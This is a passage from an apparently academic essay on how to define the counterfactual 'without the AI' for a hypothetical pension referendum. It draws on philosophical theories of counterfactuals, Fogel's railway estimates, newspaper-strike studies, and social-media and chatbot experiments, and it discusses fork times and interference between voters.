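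Sentences about probability are easier to make true. Hájek defines "if A, it would have been p probable that C" as true when ch_t(C | A) = p. Suppose that at the fork time, given no influence from the assistant, there was a 60% chance that the broadcaster would inform most voters and a 40% chance that a rival assistant would. Suppose the reform had a 90% chance of failing in the first case and 40% in the second. Then:

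ch_t(C | A) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7

"The reform would have failed" and "the reform would have passed" are both false, but it is true that the reform would have been 70% likely to fail. The 70% is the chance of failure at the point where the hypothetical departs from actual history, not anyone's confidence that the reform would fail.

The calculation also avoids a choice between the broadcaster and the rival assistant, because it weights each by its chance of being the replacement. But the most likely alternative may not be the one the question is about. If the assistant's main competitor had a 95% chance of taking its place, the conditional chance would mostly reflect how people would have voted under the influence of a different AI. That would answer the losing side's complaint about this particular assistant, but not the broader question of how people would vote without AI.

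The method also requires that the chances exist. Hájek leaves open what chances are and lists several theories. On the simplest, the chance of heads is the proportion of actual tosses that land heads. We can count many coin tosses, but we have no collection of countries that relied on one assistant for years and then voted on pensions without its influence. Other theories treat chances as tendencies of physical systems or as part of the best overall summary of the world's events. These theories don't require as many repetitions, but using them to get a number for the referendum would still take a lot of work.

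By Hájek's standard, most ordinary counterfactuals are false, including "if I had let go of the cup, it would have fallen", since there was a tiny chance of a freak updraft. He accepts this and explains that such sentences seem true because they are approximately true, meaning that the stated outcome had a chance close to 1. If the reform had a 99.9% chance of failing, the losing side's claim that it would have failed would be close enough to the truth for most purposes.

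The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb avoids this result by requiring only a very high chance. But under his version, a statement can be true of each region in a country and false of all of them together, which can't happen if certainty is required. Suppose the country has 20 regions, each of which would have had a 95% chance of voting no, independently of the others, and that 90% counts as very high. Then "it would have voted no" is true of every region. But the chance that all 20 would have voted no is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%, so "all the regions would have voted no" is false.

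### Setting a variable

Scientists who study cause and effect often use another method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls interventionist semantics. It starts from a causal model, which consists of variables, equations that show how some variables depend on others, and the variables' actual values. To evaluate a counterfactual, we intervene on the model by cutting the links from whatever normally determines the antecedent's variable, setting that variable to the value the antecedent specifies, and recalculating everything that depends on it. The counterfactual is true if its consequent is true in the recalculated model.

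A small model of the referendum might have these variables:

- N is the newspapers' coverage of pensions, either thin or thorough.
- S is most voters' main source of information. It is the assistant when N is thin and the newspapers when N is thorough.
- K is the percentage of voters who know that the old scheme is running out of money. It is 70 with the assistant, 60 with a rival assistant and 50 with the broadcaster.
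- Y is the percentage who vote yes, and Y = 33 + 0.3K.

In the actual country, coverage is thin, S is the assistant and K is 70, so Y is 54 and the reform passes. If we set S to the broadcaster, K falls to 50 and Y to 48, and the reform fails. If we set S to the rival assistant, K is 60 and Y is 51, and it passes.

The model also determines which background facts stay the same. Cutting the link between N and S leaves newspaper coverage thin after the intervention, because nothing we changed affects it. If the assistant had caused the thin coverage by taking the newspapers' readers, the link would run from S to N, and removing the assistant would change the coverage too. The campaign manager and the historian of the press could each draw their own model, which would make their disagreement explicit but wouldn't establish which model is right.

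The method needs a variable with defined values, and "without the AI" is not one of the values of S, because it covers several settings with different results. We could replace S with a variable whose only values are "assistant" and "no assistant", but then the equation for K would need a number for "no assistant", and whoever supplied it would have to decide what the voters would have read instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most interventionist accounts cover only very simple antecedents, and extending them to more complex ones is still a matter of research. Armstrong and colleagues' formula for reward learning avoids this problem in much the same way as this model does. The default policy is the value that somebody sets, and the environment takes the place of the equations.

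There is also a dispute about what the equations mean. The equation that sets K to 50 for the broadcaster looks like a counterfactual itself, since it describes what voters would know if the broadcaster informed them. If that is all it means, the model organises our counterfactual beliefs without explaining what makes them true. It can still be very useful, because researchers can test parts of it, for example by measuring what people learn from a broadcast, and someone who rejects the answer can point to the equation she disputes.

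The table compares what each account requires. The last column is for the case where the reform would certainly fail if the broadcaster informed the voters and certainly pass if a rival assistant did.

| Account | What the pension question needs before it has an answer | Verdict on "without the AI, the reform would have failed" |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman | A list of background facts that still hold without the AI, drawn up without assuming the result | None until the list settles who informs the voters |
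| Stalnaker, original version | A selection function that picks one closest AI-free world | True if it picks the broadcaster's world, false if it picks the rival's |
| Stalnaker's 1981 version, with supervaluation | A range of admissible choices of closest world that all have the same winner | Indeterminate if both worlds are admissible |
| Lewis | A ranking of AI-free worlds by their similarity to ours | False if the two worlds tie for closest, and so is "it would have passed" |
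| Hájek, "would" | A fork time, and chances at that time given the AI's lack of influence | False if the rival had any chance of informing the voters |
| Hájek, "would have been p probable" | The same fork time and chances, but no certainty about the result | Not a plain yes or no: failure is 60% probable if the broadcaster had a 60% chance of informing the voters |
| Interventionist | A variable with a defined value for "without the AI", and equations from that variable to the vote | True if the value is "broadcaster", false if it is "rival assistant" |

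## Removing the AI and replacing it

None of the philosophical accounts can settle how the pension vote would have gone without the AI until someone specifies who would have informed the voters instead. "Without the AI" leaves that open and could describe at least four scenarios.

The company could switch the assistant off overnight, a month before the referendum. This is removal, a baseline that takes the AI away and specifies nothing in its place. Alternatively, voters could rely on newspapers, broadcasters and ordinary search engines, in a country whose press still has reporters who understand pensions, or they could use a rival company's AI. Both are replacement, in which a specified source does what the assistant did. Finally, voters could keep the same assistant, which would still translate letters and plan meals but would decline to discuss the vote, like the declining default policy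 in the theory of reward learning.

Which scenario people have in mind depends on why they are asking. A voter who suspects the company of slanting its answers may want to know how the country would have voted with a rival's AI, because that comparison isolates what was peculiar to this assistant. Her neighbour, who thinks people should not get their politics from machines at all, wants a comparison with the press. A civil servant planning for the company's bankruptcy needs to know how people would vote if the AI were removed overnight. A baseline is admissible if neither the wording of the question nor its purpose rules it out. The neighbour's purpose rules out the rival's AI but still allows several versions of the press.

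The silent assistant would still need a rule for which questions are about the reform. A replacement would have to do more than supply news, because a newspaper that explains the reform can't read a voter's letter from the pension office and tell her what to send back. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of political conversations with AI, information seeking, writing and document processing account for 89.5% of users' turns. The conversations cover taxation, courts and state services as well as parties.

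### What people do when a source disappears

Removing the AI and adding nothing in its place seems to be the most literal reading of "without the AI". But people who lose a source of information look for another one.

On 30 June 1945, the deliverymen of eight major New York newspapers went on strike, and for seventeen days most New Yorkers could not get their usual paper. After the first week, researchers from Columbia University held 60 long interviews in Manhattan, which the social scientist Bernard Berelson described in an essay reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1960). Two polling firms also ran surveys during the strike, and in both, people said they were listening to radio news instead. New Yorkers could still buy the newspaper *PM* and a few minor papers at newsstands, or get copies of some others at the publishers' offices, so even this strike did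 not show what a city does without news.

Without the newspaper, people still had the radio for headlines, and they filled the time they normally spent with the paper mostly by reading things that contained no news. The original version of the essay, in *Communications Research 1948-1949*, quotes several people who went through the old magazines in the house. Half of those interviewed said they could not do some everyday things as well, such as choosing a film or finding out what was on the radio.

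The interviewers also asked people to identify important news stories from before and during the strike, and people did about equally well on both. Berelson called this inconclusive, because the radio covered the biggest stories and the test did not measure how fully people understood them or whether they had missed smaller ones. The same doubt would apply to the pension voters. After losing the assistant, they might all still know there was a referendum and what it was about, while far fewer knew what the reform would cost them.

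Publishers as well as readers respond when newspapers stop printing. *Time* reported that during another New York newspaper strike, a weekly, the *Enquirer*, became a daily, printed 250,000 copies on the first day and later reached 500,000. Student editors from Harvard and Yale drove down with thousands of free copies of their own papers. Suburban publishers produced special city editions during the 114-day strike of 1962–63, according to the introduction to Knowles and Hunt's *Public policy in a newspaper strike*.

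The effects of a removal also change over time. The Nelson Evening Mail's *Strike Survey* (1945) reports surveys from that year in which 76% of the public were dissatisfied with radio as a complete news service, rising to 89% after the second week. The surveys were for newspaper associations, which had an interest in the result, but it is believable that people tolerate a substitute for a few days and later find it annoying.

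Someone who favours removal can accept all this and reply that we don't have to pick a substitute, because the voters would pick one, and "without the assistant" means whatever they would have done. This is a good reply, but it works only if we also say when the assistant disappears, whether voters expect it back and what else is available at the time. Voters will ask their friends if it fails for three days, but if it disappears for three years, newspapers may have time to hire pension reporters, and removing the assistant then amounts to replacing it with the rebuilt press.

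### Railways and the canals nobody dug

Economic historians faced the same problem when they asked what railways had done for the United States. Most believed railways had been indispensable to its growth. Robert Fogel tested this belief in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) by working out what the American economy of 1890 would have been like without railways. He measured their contribution by the "social saving", the difference between what the country spent on moving goods with railways and what it would have spent without them.

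Fogel had to replace the railways as well as remove them, so in his alternative America farmers sent their goods by river, canal and wagon. Davis goes through the estimates in a review essay on the book. Fogel first considered the shipment of wheat, corn, beef and pork from the Midwest to the East and South. He had no records of the routes goods took, so he estimated which would have been cheapest with and without railways. He then added the hidden costs of water transport, such as lost cargoes and the months when canals froze. The saving from railways came to 0.6% of gross national product (GNP), a measure of everything the country produced in a year.

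For shipments within regions, Fogel made the calculation in two ways. He compared transport costs directly in a sample of counties in the North Atlantic region, which gave 2.8% of GNP. He also estimated the value of farmland that would not have been worth farming without railways, which gave 2.1%. For both figures, he assumed that nobody would have dug another canal or improved another road. But three quarters of the lost land value was in Illinois, Iowa, Nebraska and Kansas, and a small extension of the canal network could have brought all the lost land into production. When Fogel allowed for new canals and better roads, the 2.8% fell to 1.2% and the 2.1% to 1.0%.

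More than half of what railways seemed to contribute within regions therefore depended on what people would have built instead. Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* describes Fogel as having "built" the canals himself. Overall, he estimated that railways added at most 5% to the economy of 1890, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Davis expresses the conclusion as a delay, writing that without railways the country would have reached its 1 January 1890 income per person by 31 March that year.

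The main objection is that Fogel let transport change but kept too much of the rest of the economy the same. He calculated what it would have cost to move the same goods between the same places. If transport had been more expensive, there might have been fewer farms, factories and people to move goods for. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, summarises later work that estimates the loss at 25% of gross domestic product in 1890, compared with 3.2% or 2.7% in earlier estimates. Much of the railways' contribution in that work comes from growth in the national population. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether we assume that as many people would have lived in the United States without railways.

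Economists have also questioned how scenarios without railways account for canals. Swisher (2017), in *Reassessing Railroads and Growth*, imagines that Americans from 1830 to 1861 lacked the technology to build railways but could still build canals. He treats the transport network as responding to the absence of railways, so he doesn't have to decide separately how many canals to add.

For the referendum, the equivalent of the canals is the journalism that the assistant made unnecessary. If we remove the assistant but keep today's thin newspapers, as in Fogel's analysis before he added any canals, the assistant will look very important. It will look less important if we let the newspapers grow to meet the demand. But this journalism is harder to estimate credibly than canals are. An engineer can work out what a canal across Iowa would have cost, whereas the number of pension reporters a newspaper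 would have hired depends on owners, advertisers and readers' tastes in a country that nobody has observed.

The comparison with railways also makes the referendum question look easier to answer than it is in one way. These estimates all agree that railways made the country richer and disagree only about how much. The pension voters need to know the size of AI's effect, because only a large enough loss of yes votes would reverse the result.

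### Saying how the AI goes away

Two people can agree on what voters would use in place of the assistant and still disagree about how they would vote, because the assistant can disappear in more than one way. For a similar reason, some epidemiologists require a well-defined intervention, which means that a claim about what would happen under some condition has to say how the condition comes about.

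Hernán and Taubman argued for this in 2008 using obesity. Suppose we ask how many deaths would not have occurred if obese people had had a body mass index of 20, which is slim. (The index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres.) People can lose weight through exercise or liposuction, and there is no reason to expect the two to have the same effect on mortality. In an observational study, nobody knows how each slim person came to be slim. Hernán and Taubman conclude that the outcome at an index of 20 is "too vague a concept", and that any comparison using it is ill-defined. On this view, we can't say that obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year until we specify how the obese people would have reached a lower index.

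"Nobody used the assistant", like "everybody had an index of 20", is a condition that could come about in several ways. The government might have banned the assistant, which would look suspicious during a campaign for its own reform and could lose it votes. The company might have gone bankrupt, which could make voters nervous about the economy and their savings. Or users might have left after a leak of their private conversations, and their anger might have had nothing to do with pensions. In all three cases voters could end up listening to the same programmes from the same broadcaster, but vote differently depending on why they stopped using the assistant.

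*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes Hernán and Taubman's argument and rejects the rule that only interventions count as causes. Under that rule, the paper argues, states such as obesity, high blood pressure or carrying a gene for breast cancer would no longer be causes. Epidemiologists would have to give up a way of thinking that has served them well and study only interventions.

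Any description can be made more specific. "Exercise" covers running and swimming, and running covers a gentle jog and a marathon. A rule that required complete descriptions would therefore make every causal claim meaningless. A more sensible rule requires only enough detail that the missing details would not change the answer. Obesity may pass this test for some purposes, if nearly every practical way of losing weight reduces deaths. "Without the AI" passes only if the winner would be the same however voters lost the assistant, and nobody should assume this, because a ban and a bankruptcy are so different.

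Researchers can usually make an intervention precise by carrying it out, but *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains why this is harder for conversations with an AI. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to a rude chatbot, including a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll. The two will probably have very different conversations with it. The experiment can measure the effect of being assigned to the chatbot, but measuring the effect of the conversations themselves requires further assumptions, because they depend partly on who was talking.

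Similarly, "voters used the rival's AI" doesn't specify what they read. This is a serious problem for finding out which of the AI's sentences changed people's minds, but a less serious one for the AI-free vote. If the question is how this electorate would have voted with the rival's AI, the answer should include the therapists and trolls and the different conversations they would have had. The relevant effect is then the effect of being assigned the AI, provided that the experiment uses the same kind of people and the same AI.

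### Experiments that remove or replace a source

Several large experiments have taken a source of political information away from people or given them a different one. Their effects on votes have mostly been small or undetectable, though none involved a source as dominant as the pension assistant.

The closest thing to removing the AI is an experiment on social media before the 2020 American presidential election. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They randomly chose 27% to receive $150 for deactivating their account for the six weeks before election day. The rest received $25 to do so for one week. Participants could spend the freed time however they liked.

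The behavior of people who left Facebook or Instagram suggests that people don't always replace a source they lose. Among those who let the researchers track their phones, people who kept Facebook used its app for about 43 minutes a day. Those who gave it up spent about two more minutes a day on Instagram, eight more on other social apps and one more on news apps. These make up about a quarter of the 43 minutes, and the rest went to other apps or to activities that the researchers could not see. People who left either platform also reported getting political information slightly less often, about 25 times a week instead of 26. They reported getting less of it even from television and online news. Allcott and colleagues suggest that these people may have been getting some of this news through Facebook and Instagram.

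New Yorkers lost their main source of news in 1945 and looked for another. Facebook users in 2020 lost one source among many, during a campaign that was hard to avoid, and seem to have felt little need to replace it. The pension voters would be more like the New Yorkers, but they would have no substitute as readily available as radio was.

People who left Facebook became worse at recognising recent news events, by about 0.1 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the gap between graduates and non-graduates. They may have become slightly better at telling true stories from misinformation, though this result was not statistically significant. Turnout hardly changed. Leaving Facebook appeared to reduce Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote within the sample by 1.16 percentage points, but the estimate narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. If the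 effect is real, it could decide a close election but would not be enough to reverse a vote of 54 to 46.

In a related experiment, users kept the platforms but lost one kind of content, much as they would if an assistant stayed silent about the vote. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the same election. The samples included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. The researchers detected no effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. But most presidential advertisements targeted a party's own supporters, who had less to learn from them. An assistant's silence could matter much more, because voters consult it for answers, whereas they had not asked to see the advertisements.

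The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the effect of replacing one specified news source with another. They paid some regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its more liberal competitor CNN. According to Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, the 763 participants watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week. The researchers offered about 40% of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN in prime time. This group watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week for nearly four weeks in September 2020. Broockman and Kalla explain in an interview with Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they checked this viewing with quizzes about the programmes, and participants answered an average of 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

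The change affected what viewers knew and some of what they thought. Those paid to watch CNN were 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail, according to the Yale Alumni Magazine. They also rated Trump about 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer", a scale of how warmly people feel about a politician. Their attitudes to policing, climate change and race hardly moved, and Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how they voted. Two months later most of them had gone back to Fox, and the differences had largely faded, although Kalla describes the later data as inconclusive.

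This experiment shows why it helps to specify what replaces a source. Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes to each channel leaving out stories that embarrass its own side. If they had paid people to watch another conservative channel instead of Fox, very little might have changed. They also chose viewers with strong political opinions and years of exposure to attacks on CNN. These viewers might be expected to resist, so the changes in their beliefs are impressive. But the lack of any effect on their votes is weak evidence about people who are undecided about a pension reform.

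The most direct comparison with AI is *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers recruited 1,147 people in the UK and randomly assigned 584 to use a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and 563 to use a search engine. Each person rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale, researched two of these topics with the assigned tool, and then rated the statements again.

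On the topics they researched, both groups came to believe true statements more and false statements less. In the statistical model, research had an effect of 0.26, and using a chatbot added only 0.02. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the other group. Research also made people more likely to agree with progressive statements than conservative ones, with almost no difference between the tools.

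The same data therefore give two answers to the question of what the AI contributed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concludes that chatbots left people better informed, compared with doing no research. It adds that the gain was almost exactly the same with a search engine, so the AI made hardly any difference compared with search. Both comparisons are valid. The first corresponds to removing the AI and the second to replacing it, and a dispute about which one shows the chatbot's "real" effect would not be a dispute about the evidence.

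The near-zero difference is also uncertain. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat an effect between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, but their 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13. The data are therefore consistent with no difference, but also with a difference half as large as the effect of doing research. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 date from 2024, and people may learn more, or different things, from later systems. Participants also had a working internet to search. If most people in a country had relied on one assistant for years, a search engine might find much less worth reading about pensions.

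### When everyone loses the source

These experiments changed the information some people received while everyone around them carried on as before. About 5,400 people gave up Facebook for six weeks while tens of millions kept using it. But to work out how people would vote without AI, we have to imagine the whole electorate without the assistant.

The difference would be unimportant if each person's vote depended only on his or her own sources. But people discuss politics, and they live in a society that other people's sources help to shape. Statisticians call this interference: one person's outcome depends on what other people are exposed to. We can write a voter's chance of voting yes as Y(own, others), where each entry is 1 for people who have the assistant and 0 for people who don't. An experiment on a few voters estimates

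Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

because everyone else still has the assistant. The losing side wants to know about

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

where nobody has it. No number of volunteers makes the experiment measure the second difference if researchers keep recruiting them one at a time from a country that still uses the assistant. A larger sample only makes the estimate of the first difference more precise.

Suppose, for illustration, that a voter has a 44% chance of voting yes on a reform if neither she nor anyone around her has used the assistant. Using it herself adds 2 points, and living among people who use it adds 8, because she hears its arguments from colleagues and family. With the assistant everywhere, 54% vote yes and the reform passes. It would have failed if nobody had used the assistant, since only 44% would have voted yes. But an experiment that takes the assistant away from a few hundred people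 finds that 52% of them vote yes, because the people around them still use it, and the government wrongly announces that the reform would have passed anyway.

Interference can also make an experiment overstate the AI's effect. Suppose instead that the starting chance of a yes vote is 52% and that using the assistant adds 10 points. The no campaign notices how many people use the assistant and responds with heavy television advertising, which lowers everyone's chance of voting yes by 8 points, so the result is again 54%. People in the experiment who lose the assistant still see the advertising, so only 44% of them vote yes, and the reform seems to have passed because of the AI. But if nobody had used the assistant, the no campaign would not have run those advertisements, and the reform would have passed with 52%.

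Allcott and colleagues warn that deactivating many users, or eliminating Facebook or Instagram, could have "general equilibrium" effects on how people get information and what news organisations cover. Economists use the term for what happens once everyone has adjusted to everyone else's changes. No newspaper would hire a reporter because 5,400 people had left Facebook, but many might if everyone left. The canals in Fogel's alternative America are a similar effect. A single farmer who could not use the railway would have had to use existing waterways and roads, but if no farmer could use it, the country would have had good reason to build more of them.

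Newspaper strikes come closer to removing a source of information for everyone, and some of their effects would not show up in an experiment on individual readers. During the 1962–63 strike in New York, Knowles and Hunt, two *New York Times* reporters idled by the strike, looked at how the city functioned. An extract published by Longreads (2012) describes their findings. A health campaign against venereal disease was "seriously impaired". A civil rights group's boycott of a milk company lost much of its force. The city's building commissioner complained that a $500 fine worried slum landlords less without an accompanying story in the *Times*.

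The landlord behaved as he did because he was worried about what other people would read, whether or not he had a newspaper himself. If researchers had paid a few hundred New Yorkers to give up the *Times*, they would still have lived in a city where landlords feared publicity. Similarly, a minister may describe the pension reform more honestly because she knows millions of voters will ask the assistant to check her figures. A voter who never uses the assistant benefits from this too, and would lose the benefit only if most other people stopped using it.

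Strikes have their own weaknesses as evidence. New Yorkers knew that their newspapers would probably return, so they had little reason to found new ones or make lasting changes. Knowles and Hunt also couldn't compare New York during the strike with New York over the same period with newspapers. Their examples make it plausible that the strike changed how the city worked, but we can't tell from them by how much.

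An experiment on whole communities would do better. Researchers could switch off the assistant in randomly chosen towns for several months and compare their votes with those of other towns. This would capture much of the influence that neighbours and colleagues have on each other, and perhaps some changes in the local press. It would miss national effects, because ministers, party campaigns and national newspapers would still be responding to a country where most people had the assistant. Switching it off nationwide would solve that problem but leave no towns for comparison. Voters would also still be influenced by what they had learned from the assistant, and newspapers would already have spent years losing readers to it.

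## How far back the AI-free history must begin

Someone who asks how the country would have voted without AI may reasonably object that switching the assistant off just before the referendum is too late. So even people who agree on who would have informed the voters instead must also agree on a fork time, the moment when the imagined history departs from the actual one. Until that moment, everything happens as it did, including every answer the assistant gave.

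### Four dates for one vote

Suppose the company released the assistant five years before the referendum, and the campaign lasted six weeks.

The latest starting point worth considering for the AI-free history is polling day. The assistant stops working when the polls open, so nobody can ask it at the last minute what the ballot wording means. Almost everyone votes as they actually did, and the reform still gets 54%.

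If the AI-free history begins at the start of the campaign, voters follow the arguments on television and in newspapers. But they already believe the old scheme is running out of money, because they have read this in the assistant's answers for years, and they compare pensions with wages because those answers always did. In this hypothetical, the reform gets 51%.

If the AI-free history begins just before the assistant's release, voters never get those beliefs from it, and perhaps only 46% vote yes. But a lot else can change in five years. Newspapers keep readers they lost in the real history, ministers face different questions, and people who asked the assistant which job to take or whether to move house make some of those decisions differently.

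The fork could come earlier still, before anyone had developed AI of this kind. This answers the objection that people would otherwise have used a rival's assistant. It also changes a decade or more of office work, schooling and research, and quite possibly the finances of the pension scheme, which depend on what people earn and how long they work. It is hard to give even an invented number for this vote. There is also no obvious date to choose, since machine-learning systems were ranking search results and social media posts long before most people had talked to a chatbot. Anyone who thinks those systems distorted the news as well has a reason to go back further.

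The reform passes if the AI-free history begins at the start of the campaign and fails if it begins at the AI's release, so the starting date can matter as much as the choice of what replaces the AI. If the history begins late, the society changes little, but voters still hold beliefs that the AI shaped. Starting early enough to remove those beliefs produces a different society, and it is less clear why that society's decision should show what this one would have decided.

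Read literally, the condition that "the AI had not influenced the voters" requires history to fork no later than the AI's release, because by the start of the campaign the AI had already influenced them for nearly five years. Someone who prefers a fork at the start of the campaign can answer that the question is about influence on this vote, and that few people gave the retirement age much thought before then. That may be true of many referendums, but it is less convincing where the assistant spent those years answering people's questions about their savings.

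### Whether a middle date escapes

A compromise date, such as two years before the vote, could easily have both faults. Voters would keep three years of the assistant's influence, and we would still have to imagine two years of altered history.

But a recent starting point can work if the influence that matters is also recent. Suppose the government first proposed the reform eighteen months before the referendum, and until then the assistant had said almost nothing about the retirement age. Starting the AI-free history two years before the referendum removes nearly everything the assistant told people about the reform and leaves most of the country's recent history unchanged. More general effects remain, such as people's trust in the assistant, their sense of whether governments can afford things, and the press's loss of its pension reporters. How serious this is depends on how much a voter's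 general outlook shapes her view of the particular reform. It may have very little effect on her view of an obscure change to pension accounting, but it probably has a good deal of effect on her view of how long people should have to work.

The dilemma nearly disappears for an AI with a short history. If the company had released the assistant four months before the vote, after the government had called the referendum, a fork on the day before the release would be early enough that voters had learned nothing from the assistant, and late enough that we would have to imagine only four months of a country much like the real one. There would still be some doubt about how people would have voted, but no more than there is about how they would have voted if one party had chosen a different leader.

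That escape works only if the question is about this particular assistant. A country might adopt a new assistant four months before a vote after years of relying on older ones. Asking how it would have voted without any AI then means imagining those earlier years without AI too. The same distinction applies to the experiment that paid Americans to leave Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election. Most participants had presumably used Facebook for years, and leaving in September didn't undo any effect it had already had on their politics.

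So the dilemma need not apply to every AI-free vote. It gets worse the longer the AI has been in use, the more widely people use it, and the more it shapes general attitudes instead of opinions on one issue. All three factors make the dilemma serious in the case of the pension assistant.

### Small departures and ramps

Philosophers have also had to choose when an imagined history departs from the actual one, mostly for single events. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) has the imagined world match ours until shortly before the supposed event, then diverge through a "small miracle", a minor, local violation of our laws of nature. In his example, a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, and from then on everything follows the ordinary laws, including Nixon's pressing the button.

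In the pension case, no small miracle on the eve of the campaign would free the voters from the assistant's influence. We would have to alter the memories of several million people at once, which is the sort of large, widespread violation that it matters most to avoid on Lewis's ranking. Five years earlier, a small miracle would be enough. An investor misses a train, the company doesn't get its money, and it never releases the assistant. Lewis's ranking therefore favours a fork shortly before the release.

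Lewis allows for a transition period between the fork and the antecedent, and he accepts that the transition might go in various ways, so there may be no detailed truth about it. This is not a problem in the Nixon example, because it doesn't matter which thought led him to press the button. But it matters a good deal whether the assistant failed because an investor missed a train or because a scandal turned the public against technology companies, since voters might still be angry about the scandal five years later.

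Hájek calls the same period a "ramp" from the actual world to the antecedent, a term he takes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. If the ramp starts too late, Nixon has to lunge for the button at the last second, and if it starts too early, we make gratuitous changes to the distant past. Hájek's rule that the fork should come "shortly, but not too shortly" before the antecedent is meant to avoid both problems.

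He says explicitly that the antecedent can cover a period, as in "the atom decays last year", so the rule can handle five years of influence by placing the fork shortly before they begin. When the antecedent is that Nixon presses a button, a fork shortly before the press keeps nearly all of history fixed and still gives him time to walk across the room. For the assistant, a fork shortly before the influence began is long before the vote, so we lose five years of history that we would have liked to keep. Neither Hájek's rule nor Lewis's is wrong about such cases, but Hájek and Lewis developed them with brief events in mind, where a smooth departure from actual history loses almost none of it.

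Hájek also suggests a rule of thumb, separate from his definition, that we typically imagine the antecedent when it had its best chance, so we picture Nixon reaching for the button at the height of the Cold War. If the company nearly went bankrupt eighteen months before the release, that would be a natural place to fork. If a regulator also came equally close to refusing it a licence a year later, there would be two natural places. Hájek says that the consequent has to be certain at all such times. The losing side would then have to show that the reform was sure to fail both without the company and if the company survived but could not release its product.

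The blog post *A fork time puzzle* shows that long periods cause difficulties even in simple cases. The philosopher John Pollock imagined that a thief had two opportunities to steal his coat last night. Lewis's ranking implies that if someone had stolen it, the theft would have happened at the second opportunity, because that world matches ours for longer. This seems wrong. Bennett's solution was to put the fork before the night began, so that the theft could have happened at either opportunity.

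But an early fork can also undo events that we meant to keep. The post adapts an example in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. The claim that Jack would have helped if Jim had asked him yesterday morning or today seems false, because Jack would have refused today. Yet if history forks yesterday morning, before the quarrel, the claim comes out true. Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so the easiest way to have him ask today is to have no quarrel, and then Jack helps him. The post ends without a solution or a settled view.

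The coat case differs from the assistant case in how long the change must last. A theft takes only a moment, so Lewis's ranking can place it at the last opportunity, but the assistant's influence has to be absent for the whole five years. A closely parallel dispute still arises. If we go back five years to remove the assistant, the unions' campaign against the reform might disappear too, and so might the budget crisis that led the government to propose it. We could insist on keeping both, but then we would be writing the history ourselves, and the fork time would no longer determine it.

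Social scientists who study single cases have a related principle, which Mahoney and Barrenechea call the "minimal-rewrite" rule in *The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation*. Roughly, researchers should change as little of history as they can. For the vote, the smallest change is the polling-day fork, which removes hardly any influence, so the rule helps only after someone has decided how much influence to remove. Hendrickson argues more generally, in *Counterfactual reasoning and the problem of selecting antecedent scenarios*, that the major philosophical theories, including Lewis's and Stalnaker's, cannot determine which scenario to start from. The pension case gives his argument at least some support, because Lewis's ranking can suggest a date but not which of several AI-free countries develops after it.

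### Elster's objection

Early forks face a further objection, which the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster raised in *Logic and Society* (1978). To say what would have followed from an imagined starting point, we need a theory of how the relevant part of the world works. But a theory strong enough for this may also imply that the starting point could not have come about.

To work out what newspapers would have been like after five years without the assistant, we need a theory of why readers leave newspapers. A good one might say that people move to whatever answers their own questions quickly at the lowest price. Given the computers, data and investors that existed five years ago, the same theory may well imply that some company was bound to offer an assistant and that most people were bound to use it. Let T be the theory, B the facts before the fork, A the antecedent that there was no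 assistant after it, and C the claim that the reform failed. We want T, B and A together to imply C. If T and B already imply that A is false, the three are inconsistent, and anything follows from inconsistent premises, including that the reform failed and that it passed.

One reply is that few social science theories imply that any outcome is inevitable. If the theory gives an AI-free country a 2% chance, we can still ask what would probably have followed in that 2% of cases. Another is that Lewis introduced his small miracle to exempt the starting point from the laws, which then run as usual. Cutting a link in a causal model does the same thing, because we set the source of information to "newspapers" without asking how that could have happened.

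Both replies work well for a brief event but are weaker over five years. After the investor misses his train, the theory applies again, and if it makes assistants nearly inevitable, it predicts that another company will release one within a year. Keeping the country free of AI would then require a second miracle, and probably a third. Alternatively, the government could ban assistants and enforce the ban for five years, but such a government would be so unlike the actual one that its pension policy might be different too. A probabilistic theory has a similar problem, because the 2% of histories without AI are likely to be unusual in other ways. Perhaps most of them contain a war or a financial crash.

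Elster's targets included work in economic history. One reply to him, *III. Counterfactuals and the new economic history*, argues that concentrating on broad philosophical questions may obscure how much of the controversy in that field was about facts and magnitudes. That seems right for many counterfactuals, including the pension vote with a late fork. To estimate how people would have voted after six weeks of television, we need to know what viewers learn from television and how that affects their votes. A theory of those effects does not imply that the assistant had to stay on. Elster's objection applies to theories of why whole technologies arise and spread, which we need only if we choose an early date.

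### Baselines for an AI's side effects

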